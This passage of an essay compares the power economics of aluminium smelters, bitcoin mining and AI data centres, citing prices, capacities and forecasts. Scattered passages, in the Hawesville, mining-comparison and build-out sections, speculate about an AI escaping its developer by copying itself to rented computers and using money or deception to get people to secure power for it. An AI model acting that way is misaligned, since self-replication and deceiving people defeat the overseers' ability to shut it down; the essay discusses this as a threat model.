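Losses and supporting equipment raise the total to roughly 14 megawatt-hours according to AlCircle's *GSI steps up critical minerals push as fresh exploration milestones emerge*, or 15 according to ING's *Aluminium smelter shutdowns threaten Europe's green transition*. Better cells can lower the voltage and the losses, but not the number of electrons required. ING puts electricity at about 40 percent of a typical smelter's production costs, more than any other expense.

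A smelter can't save money by running only when electricity is cheap. If the power is off for more than a few hours, the metal and salt freeze inside the cells, and restarting them is slow and expensive. Nor can it pass on a local rise in power prices, because aluminium sells at a world price. On 24 November 2026 that price was $2,761.50 a tonne, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *LME三个月期铝跌超3%* (2026). With 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, the electricity bill compares with it as follows:

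| Power price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per tonne | Share of the metal price | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $420 | 15% | $2,340 |
| $60 | $840 | 30% | $1,920 |
| $150 | $2,100 | 76% | $660 |

The last column has to pay for nearly two tonnes of alumina, as well as carbon, labour and repairs. Suppose these cost $1,500, which is roughly what figures from the Mozal smelter, discussed below, imply. The highest power price at which a smelter breaks even is then:

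(metal price − $1,500) ÷ 14 megawatt-hours

At the November 2026 metal price, this gives about $90 per megawatt-hour. In March 2023, when aluminium sold for about $2,300, it would have given only $57. The same electricity price can therefore be affordable one year and cause losses in another, which is one reason smelter operators want long contracts at much lower prices. A new smelter also has to repay its construction cost. The Aluminum Association, the US industry's trade group, says a new smelter would need a contract of at least 20 years at or below $40 per megawatt-hour (*Powering Up American Aluminum*, 2025).

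### The European closures

Wholesale electricity in Germany rose from an average of about €30 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €97 in 2021 and €235 in 2022, mainly because Russia cut its gas deliveries. At the 2022 average, the electricity for a tonne of aluminium would have cost about €3,300, more than the metal sold for during most of that year. Many smelters had contracts that protected them from the full wholesale price, but Argus Media's *Energy price highs bite in European Al market* reported that their energy prices had still more than doubled, and in some cases tripled.

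European smelters began cutting production in October 2021, months before the invasion of Ukraine. Reuters' *Factbox-Europe's aluminium smelters cut output as power crunch intensifies* (2022) lists ten that had cut output or were about to. The cuts total just under 1 million tonnes a year, out of European capacity of about 4.5 million.

According to ING, the suspended capacity had reached about 1.4 million tonnes, or 2 percent of the world total, by the end of 2022. ING also states that European output had fallen by more than half since the crisis began, but in the industry figures it quotes, Western European output fell by only about a sixth between December 2021 and December 2022, from a yearly rate of 3.27 million tonnes to 2.73 million.

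Some of the affected smelters reopened, while others closed for good:

| Smelter | Capacity (tonnes a year) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Ciprián, Spain | 228,000 | stopped in December 2021, restarted in 2025 |
| Dunkerque, France | 285,000 | cut output by about a fifth, announced a full restart for May 2023 |
| Slovalco, Slovakia | 175,000 | announced a stop for September 2022, no recorded output after January 2023 |
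| Talum, Slovenia | 84,000 | at 20% of capacity in August 2022, no recorded output after April 2023 |
| Uniprom, Montenegro | 61,000 | stopped in December 2021, has not returned |

The dates for Slovakia and Slovenia are the months when each country's records end in the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Production*. Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, reports the Spanish restart, with full production expected by mid-2026. San Ciprián and Dunkerque together restored about 290,000 tonnes of capacity, a fifth of what Europe had suspended. Smelters that had only cut back may also have recovered some output.

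Electricity became cheaper in 2023, but the average German price was still about €95, three times the 2020 level. Cheaper power was not always enough to bring smelters back into production. The finance chief of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian producer, said in February 2023 that the company would restart idle capacity only when it was confident of stronger demand (Fastmarkets' *Norsk Hydro to await 'comfort and visibility' in aluminium demand*).

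Some owners also had other reasons to stop smelting. Speira blamed energy prices when it announced in 2023 that it would close its Rheinwerk smelter in Germany. But Argus Media's *Europe Al cuts continue despite power relief* points out that Speira had been moving towards rolling and recycling aluminium since 2020. Recycling needs far less energy because the metal has already been separated from oxygen.

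### Mozal and Tomago

Two smelters of about the same size, Mozal in Mozambique and Tomago in Australia, faced losing affordable electricity. Mozal closed in March 2026, and governments rescued Tomago five months later.

Mozal could produce 580,000 tonnes a year (Argus Media's *Australia's South32 reviews Mozambique Al operations* (2025)) and used about 950 megawatts, mostly from the Cahora Bassa dam. According to Zitamar News' *The Mozal standoff*, Mozal paid only about $30 per megawatt-hour. The government, which owns most of the company that runs the dam, considered this a subsidy. In August 2025, President Daniel Chapo said the prices Mozal was proposing would cause the dam company to collapse (Lusa's *Mozambique* (2025)).

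At one stage, the two sides seemed close to a deal. Zitamar News' *Time running out for a Mozal deal* reported that South32, the Australian company that owns most of Mozal, would pay up to $64 and that the government wanted at least $67. The gap was about $25 million a year. But drought had reduced the dam's output, and Mozal also needed an agreement with Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company.

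South32's chief executive, Graham Kerr, told Lusa (2026) that Eskom's only formal offer was almost $100 per megawatt-hour. He gave South32's limit as $51, lower than Zitamar's figure, and said that fewer than 1 percent of smelters outside China had contracts above $50. At full output, a price of $100 instead of $51 would have added about $410 million a year to Mozal's costs. Kerr also said that energy made up a third of those costs. If he meant with power at $51, Mozal's other costs were about $1,460 per tonne of aluminium, and it would have lost money at Eskom's price even at the metal price of November 2026.

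South32's *Mozal Aluminium Placed on Care & Maintenance* (2026) confirms that the company idled the smelter on 15 March 2026 after six years of talks. Keeping it able to reopen costs about $5 million a year. By July, South32 had recorded $117 million in shutdown costs, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026). Mukherjee's *South32 mothballs Mozal smelter after failing to secure affordable power* (2026) reports that the company had already reduced the smelter's book value by $372 million.

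South32 has also tried to sell Mozal. In October, its shareholders approved the sale of aluminium assets to the American producer Alcoa for up to $5.6 billion, but the deal excluded Mozal (Diarra, 2026, *South32 Alcoa Sale Skips Mozambique Smelter*). The smelter was still idle in November, according to Szombathy (2026, *Primäraluminium*).

Tomago is Australia's largest smelter, with a capacity of about 590,000 tonnes a year. Its majority owner, the mining company Rio Tinto, had warned that the smelter might close when its power contract ended in 2028. In August 2026, the federal and New South Wales governments agreed to provide A$2.5 billion, or US$1.76 billion (Mishra, 2026, *Australia, NSW governments commit $1.76bn to Tomago Aluminium*). Rio Tinto also secured renewable electricity until 2038 (Fargher, 2026, *Rio Tinto & Tomago Aluminum*).

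The public money comes to about US$300 per tonne, or US$21 per megawatt-hour, if spread over ten years at full output. It also comes to about A$2.5 million for each of the roughly 1,000 direct jobs, although the governments expect to protect thousands of indirect jobs too. A month later, another of Australia's four big smelters received A$200 million and a five-year power deal (Wilson (2026), in *Aluminium smelter secures five-year power deal and $200 million state-federal bailout*).

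Australia could afford such support much more easily than Mozambique could. Supporting Tomago would cost about 0.01 percent of Australia's GDP a year for ten years. Covering the gap between South32's limit and Eskom's offer would have cost about 2 percent of Mozambique's GDP a year.

### Where production went

World output kept growing during the European closures. It rose by 2.4 to 2.9 percent a year between 2020 and 2023 and reached 73.8 million tonnes in 2025 (AlCircle's *World primary aluminium production growth hits 5 year low in 2025*). The capacity Europe suspended was less than the typical yearly increase in world output.

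Smelting in the United States had been declining for much longer. The country had 33 smelters in 1980, according to Canary Media, and has four active ones now, according to S&P Global (2026). Output fell from 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 to 0.66 million in 2025. Rising electricity rates were a major cause, but Canary Media says cheap Chinese metal also sped up the decline after 2001.

China produced 59 percent of the world's aluminium in 2024 (Hasanbeigi and Springer, *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025*, 2025). Most Chinese smelters run on coal power, though some have moved to provinces with hydropower. Worldwide, hydropower and other renewables supply 39 percent of smelting electricity, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aluminium Industry Net-Zero Tracker* (2024).

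China's aluminium output is now growing more slowly because of policy, not because electricity is too expensive. The government limits the industry to 45 million tonnes a year to curb overcapacity and environmental damage. Output reached 44.2 million tonnes in 2025 (Mysteel's *IAI* (2026)), and growth slowed to 0.6 percent in the final quarter. Some of the expansion has shifted to South-East Asia. Merrill reports a new smelter in Indonesia with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes, almost enough to replace Mozal.

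World output fell by 1 percent in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of a 31 percent drop in the Gulf states, Szombathy reports. The war there had reduced the region's daily production in April to 62 percent of its prewar rate, S&P Global (2026) reported in May. African output fell by about a quarter, partly because Mozal closed.

### What separates closure from survival

Electricity's share of costs is a poor guide to which smelters close. Electricity makes up a third of costs at Mozal, which closed, but over 40 percent at Tomago, which stayed open. If electricity is 40 percent of costs, doubling its price raises total costs by 40 percent, but the share doesn't indicate whether the price will rise or whether someone else will cover the increase. Smelters survive if they have a long contract for cheap power or a government willing to cover the increase.

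The share does help explain which industries can outbid others for electricity. In June 2022, Century Aluminum began idling its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, after its power costs had more than tripled (Fastmarkets' *Century's Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*). TeraWulf is now building a 482-megawatt data centre on the site and has leased it to Anthropic for 20 years. TeraWulf expects a 3 percent local tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies a power price of about $55 per megawatt-hour at full load. It has agreed to bear any increases in that price.

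Alcoa's finance chief, quoted by S&P Global, wants electricity for a smelter at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour and says data centres pay more than $100. Data centres can afford this because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Anthropic's equipment at Hawesville alone will cost about $10 billion.

High electricity prices can therefore close a particular plant without reducing the world's output. An AI system that earned barely enough to pay for its computing could similarly be priced out of a data centre, much as Mozal lost its power supply. But a smelter's owner has to build new cells elsewhere, whereas an AI could copy itself to any suitable computer it could rent. A price rise in one country would not stop the AI from spreading if computing remained affordable in another.

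## Bitcoin mining

Like aluminium smelters, bitcoin miners turn electricity into a product that sells at a world price. But miners can move to cheaper power much faster than smelters can, because their machines fit into shipping containers and need little more than a shed, a power line and a slow internet connection. Bitcoin mining is the closest any industry comes to a population of computers that moves to wherever electricity is cheapest, and China has tried to get rid of it.

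### A fixed reward

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record of payments. Miners compete to add the next batch of payments, known as a block, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. Their machines combine the block with an arbitrary number, put the result through a fixed scrambling formula and check whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, they try another number. The first miner to succeed receives newly created coins, plus the fees that users attach to their payments.

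The software resets the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to win a block, every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. The resets keep blocks arriving ten minutes apart. If the number of machines doubled, blocks would arrive every five minutes until the next reset, and after that each machine would earn half as much as before. Since April 2024 the reward has been 3.125 coins a block, so miners share about 164,000 new coins a year no matter how many machines they run or how much power they use.

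### How revenue limits electricity use

Gonzalez-Barahona (2021), in *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners*, starts from the assumption that miners as a group will not spend more than they expect to earn:

other costs + electricity used × power price ≤ new coins × bitcoin price + fees

If electricity makes up a fixed share of all costs, the most they can use is:

maximum electricity = (new coins × bitcoin price + fees) × electricity's share of costs ÷ power price

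The network's total computing power does not appear in this formula. More efficient machines make more guesses per joule, but other miners buy them too, so the difficulty rises. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), mining machines became about two and a half times as efficient between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, yet the network's electricity use more than doubled.

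Miners as a group tend to spend about as much as mining earns, because anyone can join them. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) explains that computing power enters while mining earns an expected profit and leaves when it makes an expected loss, so in the long run revenue equals cost. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2021) used a model of free entry to forecast the network's computing power accurately from the bitcoin price.

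The formula needs two more numbers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining companies, which together had nearly half of the network's computing power in June 2024. Their median electricity price was $45 per megawatt-hour, and electricity made up more than 80 percent of their running costs. That share leaves out the cost of the machines. The survey put the whole network's use at 138 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $6.2 billion at the median price. A year's new coins were worth about $10.3 billion at the time, so electricity took about 60 percent of revenue. Holding the share at 60 percent and the power price at $45 gives these ceilings, leaving out fees:

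| Date | Bitcoin price | New coins a year | Ceiling (TWh a year) | Estimated use (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $70,000 | 328,500 | 307 | 180 |
| June 2024 | $63,000 | 164,250 | 138 | 138 |
| December 2024 | $93,000 | 164,250 | 204 | 183 |
| December 2025 | $88,000 | 164,250 | 193 | 190 |
| 5 December 2026 | $41,000 | 164,250 | 90 | no estimate yet |

The June 2024 figures match because the 60 percent comes from them. December 2025 is the better test. It is the date of the newest Cambridge estimate, which TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports from a talk. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the bitcoin price rose by about 40 percent and electricity use by 38 percent. The match is this close partly by luck, since the estimate is preliminary and the $45 comes from an older survey of mostly American companies.

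The other two estimates are weaker evidence that miners respond to profit, because they come from Cambridge's online index, which assumes that miners use only profitable machines (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*). The index also assumes that miners pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (EPRI (2025)).

### The crash of December 2026

The experiment in the last row of the table is still running. Bitcoin fell below $41,000 on 5 December 2026, about half its price a month earlier, after US security agencies urged faster encryption upgrades because of advances in AI (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)). Transaction fees do little to offset miners' loss, since in late November they added only 0.61 percent to the value of the new coins, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

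*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) calculates the highest electricity price at which two machines from the same manufacturer could cover their electricity bills. On 6 December, it was 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the newer machine and 3.5 cents for the older one. At the Cambridge survey's median price of 4.5 cents, the older machine loses money every hour it runs, while the newer one is still worth running even if it never earns back its purchase price.

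The short-run ceiling is therefore higher than the one in the table. If miners spent 80 percent of their revenue on electricity, they could pay for about 120 terawatt-hours a year at the new bitcoin price. They were probably using between 170 and 190 terawatt-hours a year when the crash began, since the difficulty was only 7 percent below its record. If bitcoin stays near $41,000, the network's electricity use should fall by about a third, and it should fall further as machines wear out. Belov cites a forecast that the next reset will cut the difficulty by 6.6 percent, which would be an early part of that decline.

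Even at 190 terawatt-hours a year, Bitcoin mining uses only about 0.7 percent of the world's electricity supply. Scarcity affects miners only through the price of power. If that price doubled everywhere, the ceiling on mining's electricity use would halve, and if the bitcoin price then doubled, the ceiling would return to its original level.

### China's ban and other shocks

In April 2021, China had about 46 percent of the network's computing power, according to estimates based on miners' internet addresses. Many Chinese miners used Sichuan's hydropower in the rainy season and coal power in Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia for the rest of the year. In May the government announced a crackdown, and within weeks provinces ordered mines to close. By early July the network had lost about half of its computing power.

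The Bitcoin network's computing power had fully recovered by December 2021. The software had cut mining difficulty by 28 percent, the largest single cut on record, and the machines still running shared the same reward among fewer competitors. This gave owners of idle machines a strong reason to run them elsewhere. Many machines were shipped abroad, and the American share of computing power rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. GlobeChart's *Cryptocurrency Mining* notes that Texas attracted miners with cheap wind and gas power. Kazakhstan's share reached 18 percent. Some Chinese miners had gone into hiding instead of shutting down, and by January 2022 China again had about a fifth of the total.

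The ban reduced mining for half a year but hardly shows in the yearly totals for electricity use. Cambridge's revised estimates, quoted by Unlock Blockchain, are 89 terawatt-hours for 2021 and 95.5 for 2022.

In 2022 miners faced high energy prices while bitcoin lost almost two thirds of its value. Compute North, which ran mining sites for other companies, went bankrupt in September, and Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, followed in December. Core Scientific kept mining throughout its bankruptcy, for the same reason that shale wells kept pumping after their owners went bankrupt. The network's computing power still grew by more than a third over the year.

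Fortune (2022) reported that Stronghold, a Pennsylvania company with its own power plants, instead unplugged 26,000 mining machines and planned to sell more of its electricity. Mining brought in about $80 per megawatt-hour, far too little to cover both the cost of generating the power, about $40, and the wear on the machines. The company expected the switch to reduce its projected half-yearly revenue of $72 million by only $9 million. Stronghold had plenty of electricity, but other customers were willing to pay more for it.

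Bitcoin's software halves the mining reward about every four years, and in April 2024 it cut the reward from 6.25 coins a block to 3.125. Estimated electricity use fell by less than a quarter, from 180 terawatt-hours in March to 138 in June. The table suggests that revenue limited electricity use by June but had not done so in March. Bitcoin's price had risen so quickly before the halving that revenue could have paid for about 307 terawatt-hours, but miners had not yet installed enough machines to use that much. Electricity use was back above its March level by December because the bitcoin price had risen by almost half.

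### Who supplies cheap power

Since miners' total revenue is fixed, a miner does better than its rivals mainly by paying less for electricity. Some miners steal electricity or hijack other people's computers, but most look for legal sources of electricity that nobody else wants or that a government sells below cost.

Hydropower is now bitcoin miners' largest source of electricity, according to TheEnergyMag, partly because Ethiopia has attracted them with power from a vast new dam on the Blue Nile. Dams in remote places often produce more electricity than local customers can use or power lines can carry. Oil wells also produce surplus energy, because natural gas comes up with the oil, and companies usually burn it on the spot where no pipeline exists. Miners can instead use the gas by bringing a generator and a container of mining machines to the well.

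The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that this stranded gas supplied only about 3.3 percent of miners' power in mid-2024, or 507 megawatts. But oil companies flared about 139 billion cubic metres of gas in 2022. Generators with the 44 percent efficiency that the Cambridge researchers assume could turn that into about 660 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than three times what all miners use. The gas is scattered over thousands of sites, though, and each needs a generator, maintenance and someone to look after it.

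Mining costs the public more where electricity is subsidised. Iran sells electricity to households and factories for a small fraction of its value and charges licensed miners a higher rate, so many miners never apply for a licence. After blackouts in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned mining for four months and said that 85 percent of it was unlicensed. Kazakhstan kept the price of its coal power low as miners arrived from China, and its electricity demand rose by about 8 percent in 2021. The grid ran short of power, and in January 2022 its operator cut off the miners. Later rules made them pay a levy and largely restricted them to surplus power, and many moved again.

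Bitcoin miners in Texas can make money by switching off. Riot Platforms, a large mining company, buys electricity in advance at a fixed price and can sell it back when the market price is higher. During a heatwave in August 2023, it gave up 84,000 megawatt-hours and received about $24 million in power credits, according to the Cambridge report. That is about $286 per megawatt-hour, more than six times what the median miner pays for power. Much of this is ordinary resale, not a subsidy. But Texas also divides the cost of its transmission lines among large customers according to their demand during the peak hour of each of four summer months, so a miner that switches off in those hours pays less and other customers pay more.

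### What mining costs other people

Economists have estimated, but not directly measured, how mining affects other people's electricity bills. Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse compared towns in upstate New York and concluded in 2021 that mining raised yearly bills by about $79 million for households and $165 million for small businesses. For Texas, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated an increase of $1.8 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent. It simulated the grid with and without miners, so its estimate depends on which power plants it assumes would have existed anyway.

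Miners argue that their demand encourages investment in wind and solar power. Bruno, Weber and Yates (2023) tested this in *Can Bitcoin mining increase renewable electricity capacity?*, using a long-run model of the Texas market. They found that mining can increase renewable capacity but generally raises emissions too. Cambridge's preliminary estimate of mining's worldwide emissions is 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. *Taxing Bitcoin* (2022) points out that miners also affect each other, because those who decide to join ignore how their entry raises the mining difficulty for everyone else.

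Externalities like these limit mining only where a government acts on them.

### What AI pays for the same power

Since 2024, AI companies have been outbidding bitcoin miners for the miners' own sites. TeraWulf, which is building Anthropic's data centre at the old Hawesville smelter, began as a bitcoin miner. In February 2026, analysts quoted by S&P Global expected AI and similar computing to bring in 70 percent of TeraWulf's revenue that year. For IREN, another miner, they expected 71 percent, up from 3 percent in 2024.

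TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimated in September what each use of a megawatt-hour earns. The first row below applies the same division to Belov's December figures:

| Use of the electricity | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin, Antminer S21 XP, December 2026 | $59 |
| Bitcoin, Antminer S21 Pro, September 2026 | $113 |
| Bitcoin, newest machine (S23 Hyd), September 2026 | $179 |
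| Renting powered buildings to AI companies | about $140 to $200 |
| Selling AI computing, median | $941 |

In September, a landlord earned about as much from AI as from the best mining machines, but the AI contracts last for years. Under some of them, the tenant also pays for the electricity. The $941 in the last row includes the use of the AI chips, so much of it goes on hardware. Bitdeer had the highest revenue in the comparison, at about $1,213, but reported costs above that.

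Even so, the gap means that higher power prices would hurt Bitcoin miners far more than AI sellers. An extra $100 per megawatt-hour would take about a tenth of the median AI seller's revenue. It would have taken nearly all of an S21 Pro mining machine's revenue in September, and it would exceed an S21 XP's entire revenue in December. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was already paying about $322 per megawatt-hour for powered space, by TheEnergyMag's calculation.

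Fewer miners have moved to AI than the stock market suggests. Only about 10 percent of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had given any power to AI, and they named the cost of conversion as the largest obstacle. Each miner that leaves for AI also makes mining a little more profitable for the rest, and other mining has partly filled the gap. In late July 2026 mining difficulty was 19.9 percent below its November 2025 peak (*Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026)), but by 27 November 2026 it had regained nearly two thirds of the loss.

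### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people who own Bitcoin mining machines keep the profits. When China closed its mines, the owners hired trucks, found buildings abroad and signed new power contracts. An AI running without human help could move faster, but only to existing computers whose power somebody was already paying for. It would need money or deception to get people to move machines, find buildings and sign power contracts for it.

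Mining is also unusually well suited to sites with unreliable power and slow data connections. A machine that loses power for an hour loses only that hour's guesses, and it exchanges very little data with the rest of the network. A large AI model may need many chips with fast links between them, and customers expect it to answer at any time. An AI could therefore use some, but not all, of the gas wells and remote dams that a miner can. Crusoe Energy, which built its business on mining with flared gas, has run AI computing on the same supply. AI work without a deadline can also wait for the power to return.

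The limit on total revenue is the part of the Bitcoin comparison that applies least to AI. Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins, so miners as a group can earn more only if the price or the fees rise. Van Rooyen (2026) observes in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* that AI has no such cap, because its customers pay for work and more computing can do more of it. Copies of an AI offering the same service could still drive down each other's pay, much as miners do.

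## The AI data-centre build-out

The build-out of AI data centres is more direct evidence than the analogies with distilleries, trawlers, smelters and bitcoin mines. The developer pays for the power in this case. AI companies commit to electricity supplies before they know the capabilities of the models that will use them, so if one of those models turned out to be dangerous, its developer would already have bought the energy to run it.

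A model could have a lot of energy available as soon as its training ends, because the chips that trained it can also run copies of it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. Even at the pessimistic 10 kilowatts per agent assumed earlier, 10 gigawatts would run a million agents. The developer could cut the power, but only if it noticed the danger before the system copied itself elsewhere.

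### How much power AI uses

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts to run at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. Actual power use was lower, because chips rarely all run at full power and some may not have been installed yet for lack of a finished data centre.

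The newest figure for AI's power use, given for mid-2026 in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), is only "tens of gigawatts". Sales data allow a rough update. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and its *AI energy use* reports that the hardware's energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year. The power drawn by the chips sold each quarter therefore grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If AI's total power use has grown at the same rate, it will be near 54 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

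Actual consumption in 2025 can be worked out from projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA expects about 950 in 2030. In slides for the agency, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows AI-focused data centres tripling their use over that period and conventional ones adding 40 percent. If A is what the AI-focused ones used in 2025, then:

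3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

AI-focused data centres therefore used about 170 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (A), an average of 19 gigawatts. The IEA puts all data centres at 1.5 percent of world electricity demand that year, so the AI-focused ones accounted for about 0.5 percent.

This growth has continued despite greater efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply. Earlier efficiency gains in computing and cooling did limit growth, and were largely why US data centres stayed below 2 percent of the country's electricity use until 2015, according to a review by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

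The largest sites now use as much power as an aluminium smelter. These figures from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) are for IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone:

| Site | IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 |
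| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 | not in the top five |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | not in the top three | 2,263 in 2028 |
| Horinger, China (Huawei) | 170 | 351 in 2028 |

Epoch AI derives most of these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Including cooling, New Carlisle probably needs about 1,200 megawatts at its peak, compared with the 950 megawatts that Mozal used.

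According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips have become more efficient. Among the sites now under construction, Fairwater would raise the power record from 1,037 megawatts to 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028, a slower pace of doubling about every 16 months. But developers have gone from empty land to a working data centre in less than two years, so a site not yet started could still take the record by then.

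### The case for power as the bottleneck

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether developers could keep quadrupling the amount of computation used to train AI models each year until 2030. Of the four limits it examined (electric power, chips, data and unavoidable delays within the computation), it expected electric power to constrain this growth first.

The calculation began with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Each needed 1,700 watts including overheads, or 27 megawatts in total. A model on trend for 2030 would take 5,000 times as much computing. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer training runs by 3, or 24 altogether:

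27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

The study estimated that by 2030 one campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts, and that the best-supplied company could get about 8 gigawatts by linking several sites. So even the study that ranked power as the first constraint projected that the trend would continue to 2030. It projected that power would run short soon after that unless companies paid for new power stations three to five years in advance.

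Its supply forecast now looks too cautious. It projected that all AI data centres in the United States would use about 30 gigawatts by 2030. AI chips sold worldwide already needed that much power by the end of 2025. The United States had almost three quarters of the most advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. If that share applies to power too, US sites had reached about 22 of the projected 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

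Others think power already limits the build-out. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The median new US power plant waits 55 months for a grid connection, up from less than 20 in the past, according to Works in Progress. Data centres join similar queues, and connecting one may require new transformers and transmission lines. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of transformers and gas turbines have tightened over the past year.

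### The case against

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power problems will delay data centres by "months — but not years". The main reason is that chips in leading data centres cost about ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay extra to get electricity sooner.

Other figures support this. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the building and chips for a one-gigawatt site at about $30 billion, and a gas plant to power it at about $3.5 billion. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The 2024 study gives weaker support, since it expected power infrastructure to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. Tripling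 the price of power would raise the combined cost of power and chips by 18 percent if power costs a tenth as much as chips, but by 57 percent if it costs 40 percent as much, which is enough to stop many projects.

The 2025 essay supposes that US AI will need about 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than most forecasts, and looks for places to get it:

| Source | Possible supply by 2030 | Main difficulty |
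|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | more than 200 GW built worldwide | other customers want them too |
| Solar panels | 200 GW in the US, worth about 40 GW to data centres | land, and no output at night |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW | untested on this scale |

Data centres that can cut their power use when demand peaks don't need new power plants. Grid companies build for the hottest afternoons of the year, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. One study found that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, in partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Google has agreed to make cuts of this kind in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies objected when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a version that could become compulsory.

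The essay understates how much its total depends on flexible demand, the third source. American buyers provide 20 to 40 percent of the big turbine makers' revenue. If they get a similar share of 200 gigawatts of new turbine capacity, and grid planners count on only 80 percent of that at peak times, gas adds 32 to 64 gigawatts. Even if AI companies took all of it, gas and solar together would supply 72 to 104 gigawatts. To reach 100 gigawatts without flexible demand, AI companies would have to outbid nearly everyone else for new turbines, or manufacturers would have to build many more. The essay predicts some of both, and notes that planned spending on turbine production is tiny compared with spending on chips.

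A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating its own power. Small turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50 percent more than large ones, but they arrive in 18 to 24 months instead of 36 to 48. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented turbines and ran them before it had permits. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a quick solution for everyone. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects planned for US data centres, but satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started on only about a fifth. AI servers can change their demand by more than half their rated capacity within a second, so a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, which lengthens the wait for new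 turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Power is only one of several shortages. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes usable computing as the smaller of the power available and the power that the installed chips could draw. By this measure, the group finds the United States short of power and China short of chips.

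### China, where power is plentiful

If energy mattered most, China should have the largest AI data centres. Its electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's total annual consumption. After touring Chinese AI sites, the analyst Rui Ma wrote, "Everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how little cheap electricity helps without good chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. But Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, so it does only about two fifths as much computing per megawatt. Cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips if there are enough of them, but China doesn't have enough.

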